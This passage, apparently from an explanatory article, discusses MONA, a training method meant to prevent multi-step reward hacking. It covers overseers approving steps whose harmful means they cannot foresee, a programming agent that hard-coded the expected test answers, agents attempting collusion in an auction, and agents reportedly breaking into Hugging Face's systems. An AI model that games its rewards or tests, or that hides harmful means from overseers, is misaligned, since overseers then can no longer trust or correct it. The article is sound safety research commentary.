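| Sees no value in a good but unfamiliar action | The agent can learn it from later rewards | The agent has no incentive to learn it |

MONA's main advantage is that it limits the first error, which an overseer is least able to correct. The third and fifth rows show its drawback. MONA is designed to keep real results out of training, even though they can reveal that an overseer was wrong.

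The objection behind the fourth row comes from a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo, which Filan discussed with Lindner. Suppose an agent is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and predicts that it will sell well, but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda. The overseer then approves the paragraph because of predicted sales that depend on the hack.

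Filan observed that an overseer who can predict the payoff but not the harmful means of obtaining it is more dangerous than one who knows less or more. An overseer who foresees no payoff has no reason to approve the preparation, and one who sees how the agent would obtain the payoff will disapprove. Lindner thought a person was unlikely to foresee the payoff but not the means, but he agreed that a prediction market could. Traders who spot a hack can bet on a high reward without telling anyone why they expect it.

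The combination may be more common than Lindner suggests. Filan gave the example of an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a target. The overseer can reasonably predict that the company or program will meet the target without knowing how. People who appoint a manager or hire a contractor are often in this position. An overseer could refuse to approve such delegation, but Filan noted that delegation can be hard to recognise.

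A harmful sequence of actions can also earn approval by chance. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that every step towards a hack might happen to look best to people at the time. They think this is unlikely but can't rule it out, partly because longer horizons don't consistently lead to higher rewards. In one example, one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path, for a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second, for a total of −91. Short-sighted training finds the better path here only by luck, and it could lead to a hack in the same way.

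### How long a step should be

Single-step hacks remain possible under MONA. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that simply listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty kept this from increasing their reward, but under a different reward function it would have been an easy way to cheat.

The designer chooses the length of each step, and the harm an agent can do in one step depends on that length. A step could be one command, an hour of work or a whole research proposal. Lindner advises making steps as long as possible, but not so long that the agent could cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to evaluate the whole step accurately.

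Short steps limit the damage from an overseer's occasional mistakes if the agent can undo its actions. A commenter on the blog post worried that training would produce actions that impress the overseer but don't accomplish anything. One of the researchers replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu instead of the booking page, the overseer can still approve going back at the next step. The researcher also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which should prevent many such mistakes. But going back wouldn't help if the agent had already sent an email or paid a deposit.

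### The cost of relying on foresight

An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to learn strategies whose merit its overseer can't see, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a famous move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Leading players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

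Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is more favourable to MONA than it seems. Commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it, so a group of experts with time to analyse it might have approved it. Other moves that computers discovered make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a weaker program, about as good as a strong amateur, and measuring how far the trained program could surpass the weaker one. Lindner called this a great experiment.

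There is some reason to expect the trained agent to do better than its overseer. Lindner said he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. The paper also proves that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to receive after each action, the resulting agent receives at least as much reward as the expert. But this guarantee concerns the measured reward, so it doesn't ensure that the agent does what people want.

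The team has not shown how large this drawback would be in practice. Lindner told Filan that realistic demonstrations were the main thing the project had failed to achieve. The researchers also tried an auction in which they expected two agents to learn to collude under ordinary training. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

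For the AI systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They thought that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. Since then, agents that OpenAI was testing have broken into Hugging Face's systems, which makes it harder to assume that the harm will be limited. No experiment has tested whether MONA would prevent such an attack, or how much useful work an agent trained with it could still do.
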